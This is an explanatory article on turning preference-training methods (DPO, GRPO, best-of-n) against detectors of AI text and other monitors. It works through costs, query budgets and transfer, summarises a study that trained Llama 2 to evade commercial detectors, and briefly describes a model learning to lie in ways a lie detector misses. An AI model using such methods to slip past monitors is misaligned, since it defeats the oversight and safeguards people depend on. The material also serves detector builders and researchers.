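# Using Alignment Training Methods to Evade Safety Detectors: Documented Cases, Costs and Time to Break

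## Detectors and the training methods that can be turned against them

Developers make language models helpful largely through preference training. The model writes two answers to the same request, a judge picks the better one, and the training makes answers like it more probable. The judge only has to choose, so it can be a paid contractor, another language model or a program that counts words. It can also be a detector, which is any classifier, filter or monitor that scores content and flags what exceeds a threshold. Detectors exist for machine-written text, watermarks, fake photographs, attack prompts and lies. Given two essays by a language model, a detector of machine-written text will usually score one as less suspicious. A trainer who marks the less suspicious essay as better in thousands of such pairs can produce an evader, which is a model trained or sampled so that a detector fails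 to flag its output. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes training an openly available model this way against free and commercial AI-text detectors.

### What a detector returns and how to grade it

Nearly every detector computes a number internally, and the operator chooses the threshold that turns that number into a flag. A threshold that catches more targets also flags more innocent cases. Detectors differ in how much they reveal to outsiders. A commercial text detector typically shows the number, often as a percentage. A spam filter reveals only whether it flagged a message, which anyone can check by sending a test message to their own account. A monitor inside an AI company may reveal nothing if it only queues conversations for a reviewer.

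Take an imaginary school with 1,000 essays by students, 1,000 by a language model, and a detector that scores each from 0 to 100.

| Score | Students' essays | Model's essays | Model's essays after evasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 to 90 | 90 | 200 | 700 |
| Over 90 | 10 | 700 | 200 |

With the threshold at 90, the detector flags 10 of the 1,000 students' essays, a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 700 of the model's 1,000 essays, so its detection rate at that false-positive rate is 70%. Its miss rate, the share of the content it should flag that it lets through, is 30%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random item it should flag above a random item it shouldn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If you draw one essay at random from each of the first two columns, the model's essay is in the higher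 band 87.3% of the time and in the same band 11.5% of the time. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.93.

In the last column, most of the model's essays still score above most of the students', so the AUROC barely changes, to 0.91. But 500 essays have dropped below the threshold, raising the miss rate from 30% to 80%. Nicks and colleagues argue that only the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate matters in practice. They cite Vanderbilt University, which switched off its AI detector because even a 1% false-positive rate produced too many false accusations. They are surely right for anyone who has to act on a flag. AUROC is still useful for comparing detectors whose operators would choose different thresholds, and Nicks and colleagues report most of their own results that way. It can also fall below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rate the model's text as more human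 than text written by people.

### Four ways to raise a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides what developers do to a model after its initial training into imitating good answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The last two matter for detectors because both push a model toward a higher reward, the number that a training method tries to raise.

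Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns its reward from people's preferences. OpenAI set the pattern for language models with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers the contractors would prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifted the language model toward answers with a high reward, using some 31,000 prompts without human labels. To evade a detector, a trainer replaces the reward model with the detector. The detector already returns a number for any text, so the trainer needs no contractors or rankings. The method has no built-in standard that would prevent this.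 Ouyang and colleagues point out that it fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values at large.

Most training of this kind includes a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model (the model before this training). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. Far from its starting point, the model produces text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and it may collapse into a few high-scoring answers. Either way, the result is over-optimization, where the score rises so far that the quality it should measure gets worse. Someone training a model to evade detectors also needs the penalty, because without it the model could drift into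 gibberish, which may well fool a detector but is useless to a cheating student.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It starts from a fixed list of answer pairs, each with one answer marked better, and adjusts the language model so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse. The correction is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The formula still includes the reference model, which discourages the language model from drifting far from it. People ordinarily mark the pairs, but an evader marks them using the detector's scores. Only the order of the two scores counts, so a pair scored 51 and 49 gets the same label as a pair scored 99 and 1. Because the list is complete before training begins, the detector's owner may see only one batch of requests.

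Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to reduce computation. The algorithm OpenAI had used relies on an additional network, the critic, to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the scores of the group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for one implementation, describes a loop that samples a group of answers, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean, divides by the spread, and then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. A detector can supply the scores, even if it only outputs whether an answer is flagged. If a pass counts as 1 and a flag as 0, and the detector flags three answers out of four, the mean is 0.25 and the answer that passed scores 0.75 above it. If the detector flags all four, every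 score equals the mean and the model learns nothing about evasion from that group.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Lambert treats it as a relative of rejection sampling, in which the developer then fine-tunes the model on the outputs that scored well. When a detector does the scoring, the attacker keeps the output it rates least suspicious. If the detector misses one output in five, ten independent draws will contain at least one miss about nine times in ten. The drawback for the attacker is having to query the detector again for every new piece of content, whereas training with RLHF, DPO or GRPO builds the evasion into the model's weights.

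### From spam filters to off-the-shelf training

Using a classifier's answers to evade it is older than modern language models, and spam filters are an early example. They worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that a filter can degrade rapidly after deployment because spammers change their messages in response to it. They modeled the contest as a game in which each side knows the other's costs and methods, and the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered such perfect knowledge unrealistic and gave their spammer only a test account behind the filter, which showed which messages were blocked. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned the contest into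 a training method with generative adversarial networks. One network generates samples, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. This method worked poorly for text because words are discrete, so one cannot change a word slightly to see how the other network's score responds. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score, and Nicks and colleagues liken their own procedure to a single round of the contest in which only the generator improves.

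Since then, these training methods have become available in standard software. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced a stable release of TRL, a free training library with more than 75 methods, including DPO and GRPO, and 3 million downloads a month. The company rates the hardware burden as low, with a single GPU and standard software. Users of the library's GRPO tool can supply their own reward function, use an existing classifier as the reward, or add several rewards together. Changing the reward from correct answers to answers that the detector passes therefore takes no new research. Download counts are not evidence of misuse, and the library does not provide access to the detector or ensure that the evader's output will be good. But defenders can no longer count on the difficulty of building a reinforcement-learning system from scratch, which once kept most people from attempting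 this kind of attack. Detector builders can use the same tools to run the attack themselves first.

### What the attacker can reach

How well these methods work depends on the attacker's access to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a target: complete knowledge of it, its scores, and only its final output. For detectors, it makes sense to add two weaker levels, because many attackers cannot query the real detector at all.

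| Access | What the attacker has | What it is worth in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the detector | Scoring without limit, and a direct view of which features move the score |
| Scores | A number for each item submitted | A ranking of any two outputs whose scores differ |
| Flags only | A yes or no for each item | A ranking only where the detector flags one output and passes another |
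| Surrogate only | A different detector, run freely in place of the target | Scoring without limit, useful as far as the evasion carries over |
| Public description only | A paper or a product page | Guidance for choosing or building a surrogate |

An attacker who relies on scores or flags also has a query budget, the number of times the target detector will score the attacker's content. For a commercial service, this depends on money and account limits. Lowd and Meek trained two simple filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let an algorithm, using only the filters' flags, disguise a spam message by adding or obscuring words. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the algorithm could try, and the median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the algorithm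 never found a first word that changed the filter's decision, although Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get past this by starting from different messages. Preference training spreads its queries over everything the evader will write afterwards, so a query budget that seems prohibitive for a single message can be practical for an evader.

An attacker who cannot query the target detector can train against a surrogate and hope for transfer, meaning success against a detector that was not used in training. Nicks and colleagues found strong transfer between text detectors with similar mechanisms, so a public description of the target can help an attacker choose a suitable surrogate. Hiding a detector's output limits outsiders to surrogates and public descriptions, though perhaps not completely. If detections lead to account suspensions, an attacker can treat each suspension as a flag,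 but these flags are slow and expensive to collect.

Access also helps an attacker less if they cannot use it well. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes method to suit it. Nasr and colleagues also give this attacker ample computing power, because they ask whether a defense holds at all. They would not count a defense as truly secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in 24 hours. Those 24 hours still matter to an operator deciding when to replace a detector, because they are part of the time to break, which runs from the detector's deployment until someone can evade it reliably. Retraining complicates this measure, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would help at all against a frequently retrained one tomorrow.

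### Who trains against a detector, and why

The most obvious evader is an outsider acting on purpose, such as a student with an essay due, a spammer, or someone attacking a company's AI assistant. Such a person often sees at most the detector's scores, may have to pay for queries, and succeeds when the detector raises no flag. The detector's owner keeps some control through prices, usage limits and how much detail the service shows.

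A developer may also use a detector's score as a measure of quality, with no intent to deceive anyone. For example, a company that wants more lifelike pictures can reward its image generator whenever a fake-image detector classifies a picture as a photograph. This also trains the generator to evade the detector. If the developer runs the detector on its own machines, there is practically no limit on the number of queries. If it then releases the generator, anyone who downloads it can evade the detector without training a model themselves.

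Even without an attacker, a developer can teach a model to evade a monitor meant to catch misbehavior by training on the monitor's output. Suppose a developer adds a lie detector's score to the reward so that the model will lie less. The model can raise its reward by not lying or by lying in ways the detector misses, and training will reinforce whichever it happens to find. The detector's scores improve in both cases, so the developer can tell them apart only with an independent way of knowing which statements were lies.

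## How optimizing a detector's score produces an evader

RLHF, DPO and GRPO pursue nearly the same goal, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of π's outputs. For an evader, r is the detector's score reversed, so that a less suspicious output earns more. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same outputs. Logarithms are natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. The trainer chooses β, the reward deducted for each nat of divergence.

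This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is one minus a detector's score between 0 and 1, and two drafts of an essay score 0.9 and 0.6. With β at 0.2, training makes the second draft e^(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5, times more probable relative to the first. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 400. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, treat the reference model as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, a trainer can produce an evader without teaching the model a new way of writing, as long as the model already occasionally writes something the detector misses.

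Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing the Machine*, prove that if the reference model's average reward starts well below that of human writing, some value of β makes the optimal model's average equal to the human average. This guarantee is limited because it assumes that training reaches the optimum, and because a detector can still tell many individual texts apart when the two averages are equal.

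### The DPO loss

Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only that difference. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. Putting the two together gives the loss for one pair, which training then averages over all pairs and tries to lower:

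loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

For an evader, y_w is the output the detector scored as less suspicious and y_l is the other one. The first ratio measures how much more probable training has made y_w, and the second does the same for y_l. The function σ converts the difference into a predicted probability that the detector scores y_w as less suspicious, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair.

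To raise the prediction from 50% to 73%, training must increase the probability of y_w relative to y_l by a factor of e^(1/β). Nicks and colleagues tried three values of β. The factor is 1.2 for β = 5, 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. The largest factor is a relative change of only 18% per token when spread over 120 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time.

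A detector doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model well, because the model assumes a judge whose choices vary when two outputs are close, and a detector usually returns the same verdict every time. Wang and colleagues point out that a detector's labels match the model approximately if the reward is the detector's score multiplied by a large constant. In the exact solution, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. So β restrains DPO less when a detector supplies the labels, and the trainer also has to decide when to stop training.

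### A detector that only passes or flags

The arithmetic is simplest when the reward is 1 for an unflagged output and 0 for a flagged one. Call the miss rate on the reference model's outputs m. The factor exp(r/β) is then e^(1/β) for the outputs the detector misses and 1 for the rest, so the trained model goes unflagged with probability

m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this formula for models trained on right-or-wrong answers, and it applies unchanged here. It is easier to remember as odds, because training multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). If a detector misses 2%, the model starts at odds of 1 to 49. With β at 0.2, training multiplies those odds by about 148, to about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of passing.

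| β | Unflagged, starting from 2% | KL divergence in that case (nats) | Unflagged, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.14 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 2.4 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.9 | 99.99% |

The same β produces very different evaders depending on the detector, so Dymetman prefers that trainers pick a target pass rate and calculate β from it. To do this, they only need to estimate m from a batch of the reference model's outputs.

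GRPO optimizes against the detector more strongly than the table indicates, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For a pass-or-flag reward, this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the current pass rate, and it never exceeds one half. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the exponent changes from 1/β to 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), which is at least twice as large. With β at 0.2, that is already enough to reach the bottom row of the table. Passes also count heavily when they are rare: at a 2% pass rate, an unflagged output gets a weight of +7 and a flagged one −0.14. Mroueh proves that the pass rate settles above the reference model's as long as the reference model sometimes passes. The analysis leaves out a limit that GRPO normally places on each update, and it assumes the model can represent any distribution.

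### Sampling until an output passes

An attacker can evade a detector without training by sampling from the reference model until the detector misses an output. If the detector misses a fraction m of the model's outputs, this takes 1/m draws on average, or 50 when m is 2%. The accepted outputs follow what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with every flagged output removed. Each remaining output becomes 1/m times as probable, so the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/m), or 3.9 nats when m is 2%. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that no distribution that always passes is closer to the reference model, so any evader that always passes has a KL divergence of at least log(1/m), whatever method produced it.

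That minimum distance grows slowly as the detector improves. If the detector's owner cuts the miss rate from 2% to 0.02%, the number of draws that sampling takes rises from 50 to 5,000, but the minimum distance rises only from 3.9 to 8.5 nats. A more accurate detector is therefore a much bigger obstacle to someone who samples than to someone who has managed to train an evader.

Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tends toward the solution closest to the original model, even without an explicit penalty, because it only reweights outputs the model already produces. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO or by imitating supplied answers. GRPO hardly changed the model's results on unrelated benchmarks, while imitation lowered them substantially. The KL divergence between the original and trained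 models on the new task predicted the drop in performance, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. They didn't train against detectors, but their results suggest that an evader made by reinforcement learning would keep most of its other abilities.

Dymetman is less optimistic. The proof in *RL's Razor* assumes a convex family of models, meaning that any mixture of two models in the family is also in it. Dymetman points out that real language models often can't represent the filtered model but can easily memorize a few outputs that pass. Lowering β then drives them toward those few. In a toy example with 27 possible sequences, nine of which passed, the trained model put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2 and on a single one at β = 0.1. An evader that collapsed like this would produce the same essay for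 every student in a class, so a teacher could catch it by comparing submissions.

Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of draws in advance. With a miss rate m of 2%, at least one output passes 64% of the time for n = 50 and 95% of the time for n = 150. Researchers used to give the KL divergence as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.9 nats for n = 50 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model passes or fails with equal probability, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit. For the detector that misses 2%, the true values are 1.8 nats at n = 50 and 3.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is close to exact when the detector returns a finely graded score and the model rarely repeats an output.

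### When training costs less than sampling

Training an evader replaces most of the repeated cost of sampling with a one-time cost, which Nicks and colleagues describe as amortizing the search for an attack. In an illustrative case, training costs $300, and drawing and checking one output costs 1.5 cents. If the detector misses 2% of the reference model's outputs, an attacker needs 50 draws on average to get one unflagged output, which costs 75 cents. With the evader trained at β = 0.2, the attacker needs 1.33 draws on average, which costs 2 cents. The attacker saves 73 cents per unflagged output and recovers the $300 after about 411 of them.

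Sampling costs less than training for a student cheating on one essay, but not for a business that sells essays. The detector's accuracy also matters. If it misses 30%, sampling produces an unflagged output for only 5 cents, and the same training takes about 8,600 outputs to pay for itself. Training therefore saves the most money against good detectors, provided its price stays the same. The price may rise, because a good detector passes few outputs for the model to learn from. If checks are the only expense, $300 buys 20,000 of them, and at a 2% miss rate about 400 of those outputs pass.

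The comparison leaves out one advantage of sampling and one of training an evader. If the owner replaces the detector after 200 outputs, an attacker who trained an evader has lost money on training, while one who samples can start checking against the new detector. But the evader still works when the attacker can no longer query the detector. Without any checking, three in four of its outputs pass, compared with one in fifty from the reference model.

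### How far the score can rise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure over-optimization carefully in language models. Human judgments cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results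 up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. A proxy contains noise, so selecting the outputs it scores highest partly selects for its errors. This makes the gold score lag behind the proxy score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it wouldn't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a text detector might have learned that people make occasional typing errors, and so give its best score to a page full of them.

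In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived how the achievable gain depends on the proxy's training data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so a budget far above log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain.

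When an attacker trains against a detector, the detector is the imperfect measure. An attacker who trains on the real target's scores can't over-optimize against that detector, because its verdict is the goal, so only the quality of the output can suffer. With a surrogate, success against the real target can also peak and then decline. If the attacker builds the surrogate from the target's own verdicts and the law of Aouad and colleagues carries over, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A query limit would then help mainly if it were set low. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Both results come from reward models, so the threshold for a surrogate detector could be quite different.

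The other limit is the attacker's own quality requirement. A developer wants to stop at the peak of the gold curve, but an attacker can continue until the text is no longer good enough for its purpose. On the curves of Gao and colleagues, quality falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about seven times for reinforcement learning. These ratios are only a rough guide, because optimizing against a detector may never improve the text, in which case the curve has no rising part and the attacker reaches the limit sooner. Nicks and colleagues reached this limit in practice. Against one commercial detector, the weakest penalty they tried gave the lowest detection, but the text was nonsensical.

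### What makes a detector's output trainable

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that matter:

- Objective: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scalable: many checks can run at the same time.
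- Low in noise: the result closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Graded: the check ranks solutions and doesn't just accept or reject them.

The "law" is a rule of thumb, which Wei supports by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. A public detector that returns a percentage within a second has all five properties for someone trying to evade it. Its owner can do little about the first, because nobody disputes whether the detector flagged something, but can weaken the other four by delaying answers, limiting the number of queries, adding noise to the scores or reporting them in coarser steps.

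Coarsening has a large effect when the miss rate is low. If the service returns only flags, DPO can use only the pairs in which one output passes and the other doesn't. At a 2% miss rate, that is 3.9% of pairs, so collecting 10,000 labels takes about 255,000 pairs. GRPO has the same difficulty, because a group of G outputs with a pass rate of p provides no training signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G (*Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026). In groups of 16, that is 72% of groups at a 2% miss rate and 98% at 0.1%.

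Training can recover from this, because every increase in the pass rate makes the next groups more informative. It can also start from easier material. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a second model to pick the mathematics questions on which the first was most likely to have mixed results, and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in up to 78% fewer steps. An attacker could similarly start with the subjects on which a detector misses more.

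Noise seems to be a weaker defense. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random errors in a third of the labels, and the gain still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. The errors fell mostly on pairs that were already close, so noise that also reversed clear cases might harm an attacker more, but it would also do more harm to everyone who relies on the detector's answers.

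## Llama 2 trained against AI-text detectors

In an early and unusually detailed case, Nicks and colleagues at Stanford University trained Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, to evade six free detectors from earlier research and four commercial services: GPTZero, Winston AI, Originality.ai and Sapling. They mostly used the 7-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to train on consumer hardware. They presented a first version of the study at a workshop in 2023 and the full study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

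### How they built the training data

The researchers took the first eight tokens of texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and had Llama 2 write two continuations of each, about 120 tokens (90 words) long. A detector scored both continuations for "humanness", and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer in a DPO pair. The researchers used up to 30,000 pairs for most of the free detectors and 10,000 for those that were slow or charged for access. To test the trained model, they compared its continuations of other openings with the original human text, cut to about the same length.

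They also tried using the detector's score directly as the reward in general-purpose reinforcement learning. They report that this performed much worse than DPO but give no figures. They describe such algorithms as complex and often unstable, so the poor result may have had more to do with the algorithm than with the detectors. *AuthorMist* (2025) later reported success against commercial detectors with direct reinforcement learning.

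For each detector, they trained three models, with β at 5, 0.5 and 0.05, and kept the one that evaded best without raising perplexity by more than 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Llama 2 started at 8.7, meaning that its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 8.7 equally likely ones. They measured perplexity on human-written web text, so it shows how much general command of language the model lost in training but is only an indirect sign of how well the model writes.

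### Results against ten detectors

The two RoBERTa detectors are classifiers that OpenAI trained on examples of human and machine text. Log probability and log rank measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose words to which they assign high probability. DetectGPT and DetectLLM rephrase the text slightly and measure the drop in predictability, which is usually larger for machine text. All four methods need a language model to measure predictability. Nicks and colleagues used the original Llama 2, which favored the detectors because an operator seldom knows which model wrote a text.

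| Detector used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 9.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.53 | 8.9 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.32 | 9.0 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.7 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 9.5 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.61 | 9.5 |
| Originality.ai | 0.99 | 0.62 | 9.7 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 9.3 |
| Winston AI | 0.53 | 0.20 | 9.6 |
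| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 or 0.16 | 9.5 |

The most striking result was for Originality, which separated Llama 2's text from human text almost perfectly before the training but did only somewhat better than guessing afterwards. Sapling's performance barely changed, and the researchers don't explain why, beyond noting that it was fairly weak to begin with.

Winston and GPTZero performed close to chance before any training, so evading them proves little. Winston advertised 99.6% accuracy at the time. The test material may partly explain the difference, since teachers don't normally submit short continuations of web pages written by a model without chat training.

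GPTZero has two entries because the study reports conflicting results for it. The main comparison of commercial detectors gives its AUROC as 0.57 both before and after training, while a separate comparison of penalty strengths gives 0.16 for what appears to be the same model, with the same perplexity. This affects the conclusions, because Nicks and colleagues write that their models' text was almost completely undetectable by two of the four services, and that the other two had an AUROC below 0.5. If Winston and GPTZero are the two below 0.5, GPTZero's figure must be 0.16, and Sapling must be one of the two that could barely detect the text, despite its AUROC of 0.74. Originality is the only commercial detector that the study clearly shows going from strong to weak.

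### What evasion did to the writing

The researchers compared all three penalties on RoBERTa-large to measure the tradeoff between evasion and text quality. GPT-4 was given two continuations of the same opening, one by the original model and one by the model trained to evade detection, and picked the more fluent and coherent one.

| β | AUROC of RoBERTa-large | Perplexity | GPT-4 preferred the evader |
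|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| 5 | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

GPT-4 slightly favored the evader's text over the original model's with the two stronger penalties. With the weakest penalty, the detector rated the evader's text as more human than real human text about 72% of the time, but GPT-4 usually favored the original model's text.

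Loosening the penalty did far more damage to the text of the model trained against GPTZero, where the AUROC fell to 0.06 but perplexity rose to 29.8. One nonsensical sample begins as the abstract of a neuroimaging paper and switches mid-sentence to lost British battalions in Singapore. An attacker would have had little reason to loosen the penalty, because in the same comparison the strongest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.16 with a perplexity of only 9.5.

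Human raters judged the evader's text less favorably than GPT-4 did. Raters hired through Prolific, an online platform, compared 182 pairs of texts, each about 128 tokens long. Two people judged each pair, and 61% of the judgments favored the original model. Both raters preferred the original in 41% of pairs and the evader in 19%, and they disagreed on the other 40%. Readers therefore found the text worse after training, though often not by enough for two people to agree.

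This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 is a poor judge. It compared models trained against RoBERTa-large, while the human raters saw one trained against Originality, which had moved further from the original model as measured by perplexity (9.7 versus 9.0). The questions also differed, since GPT-4 judged fluency and coherence while the raters chose the better text overall. Both would have to judge the same texts to settle the matter.

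Training also didn't seem to make the model repetitive. Entropy, the spread of the model's predictions for the next token, was slightly higher than before training at the two stronger penalties and unchanged at the weakest. But the researchers measured it on human text to save computation, so they could have missed repeated phrases in the model's own writing.

Two older attacks did worse against RoBERTa-large than the DPO model, which lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.62 without needing a second model to rewrite its output. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered the AUROC to 0.71, but GPT-4 preferred the altered text only 13.9% of the time. Rewriting the text with DIPPER, a large paraphrasing model, kept it fluent but raised the AUROC to 0.95, making it easier to detect than untouched text.

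### Which evasion carries over to other detectors

After training a model against one detector, the researchers tested it on the others. The table gives AUROCs for the six free detectors, with a column for each of four trained models.

| Tested on | Original model | Trained on RoBERTa-large | Trained on log probability | Trained on log rank | Trained on DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
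| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Nicks and colleagues conclude that evasion transfers best to other detectors when a model is trained against one that is hard to beat. Training against log probability cut that detector's AUROC to 0.32, but the median across all six detectors was still 0.74. Training against log rank cut its AUROC only to 0.61, but the median dropped to 0.60. Among the commercial services, training against Winston left a median of 0.78 and training against Originality a median of 0.62. They suggest that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a model that learns to avoid those features also evades other detectors. A model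 can beat a weak detector by exploiting quirks specific to it. A model trained against log probability, for instance, may learn little more than to choose less predictable words, which doesn't seem to help it evade RoBERTa-large.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited, resting largely on a plot of five detectors that excludes a sixth, DetectGPT, as an outlier. DetectGPT was fairly easy to beat, yet training against it produced the lowest median, about 0.57 from the table's figures (the researchers report 0.53). Sapling is an exception in the other direction, because its score was the hardest to shift among the strong or middling detectors, but training against it left the median of the commercial comparison at 0.74, almost where it started.

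The medians also include the detector used in training. Without it, training against log rank still transfers best, with an average fall in AUROC of 0.14 across the other five free detectors. But log probability, at 0.09, comes slightly ahead of RoBERTa-large, at 0.08. The ranking therefore depends on the averaging method, and the models being compared had also drifted from the original by different amounts.

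Similarity between detectors predicts transfer more reliably. The RoBERTa detectors' scores fell together, as did those of DetectGPT and DetectLLM. The most practical example is Originality, a commercial service whose classifier is similar to RoBERTa. Training against the free RoBERTa-large detector lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 after training against Originality itself. An attacker could do this without querying Originality during training. Scores for the other three commercial services changed little. The average fall across all four was 0.075 by the study's own figures, half the 0.15 stated in its introduction.

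The same results suggest that combining unlike detectors gives some protection. DetectGPT still scored 0.81 on the model trained against RoBERTa-large, and RoBERTa-large's score rose to 0.87 on the model trained against DetectGPT. An operator running both would have had at least one working detector in either case. But the researchers didn't train against a combined score, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could easily try it.

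### How many queries it took

Each DPO pair takes two queries to the detector, one for each continuation. To see how many pairs an attacker needs, the researchers trained five models against RoBERTa-large with β at 0.5, using 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 pairs respectively. The model trained on 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 queries, already evaded the detector to a meaningful degree with only a small increase in perplexity. More data generally lowered the detector's AUROC further, while perplexity rose and fell without a clear pattern.

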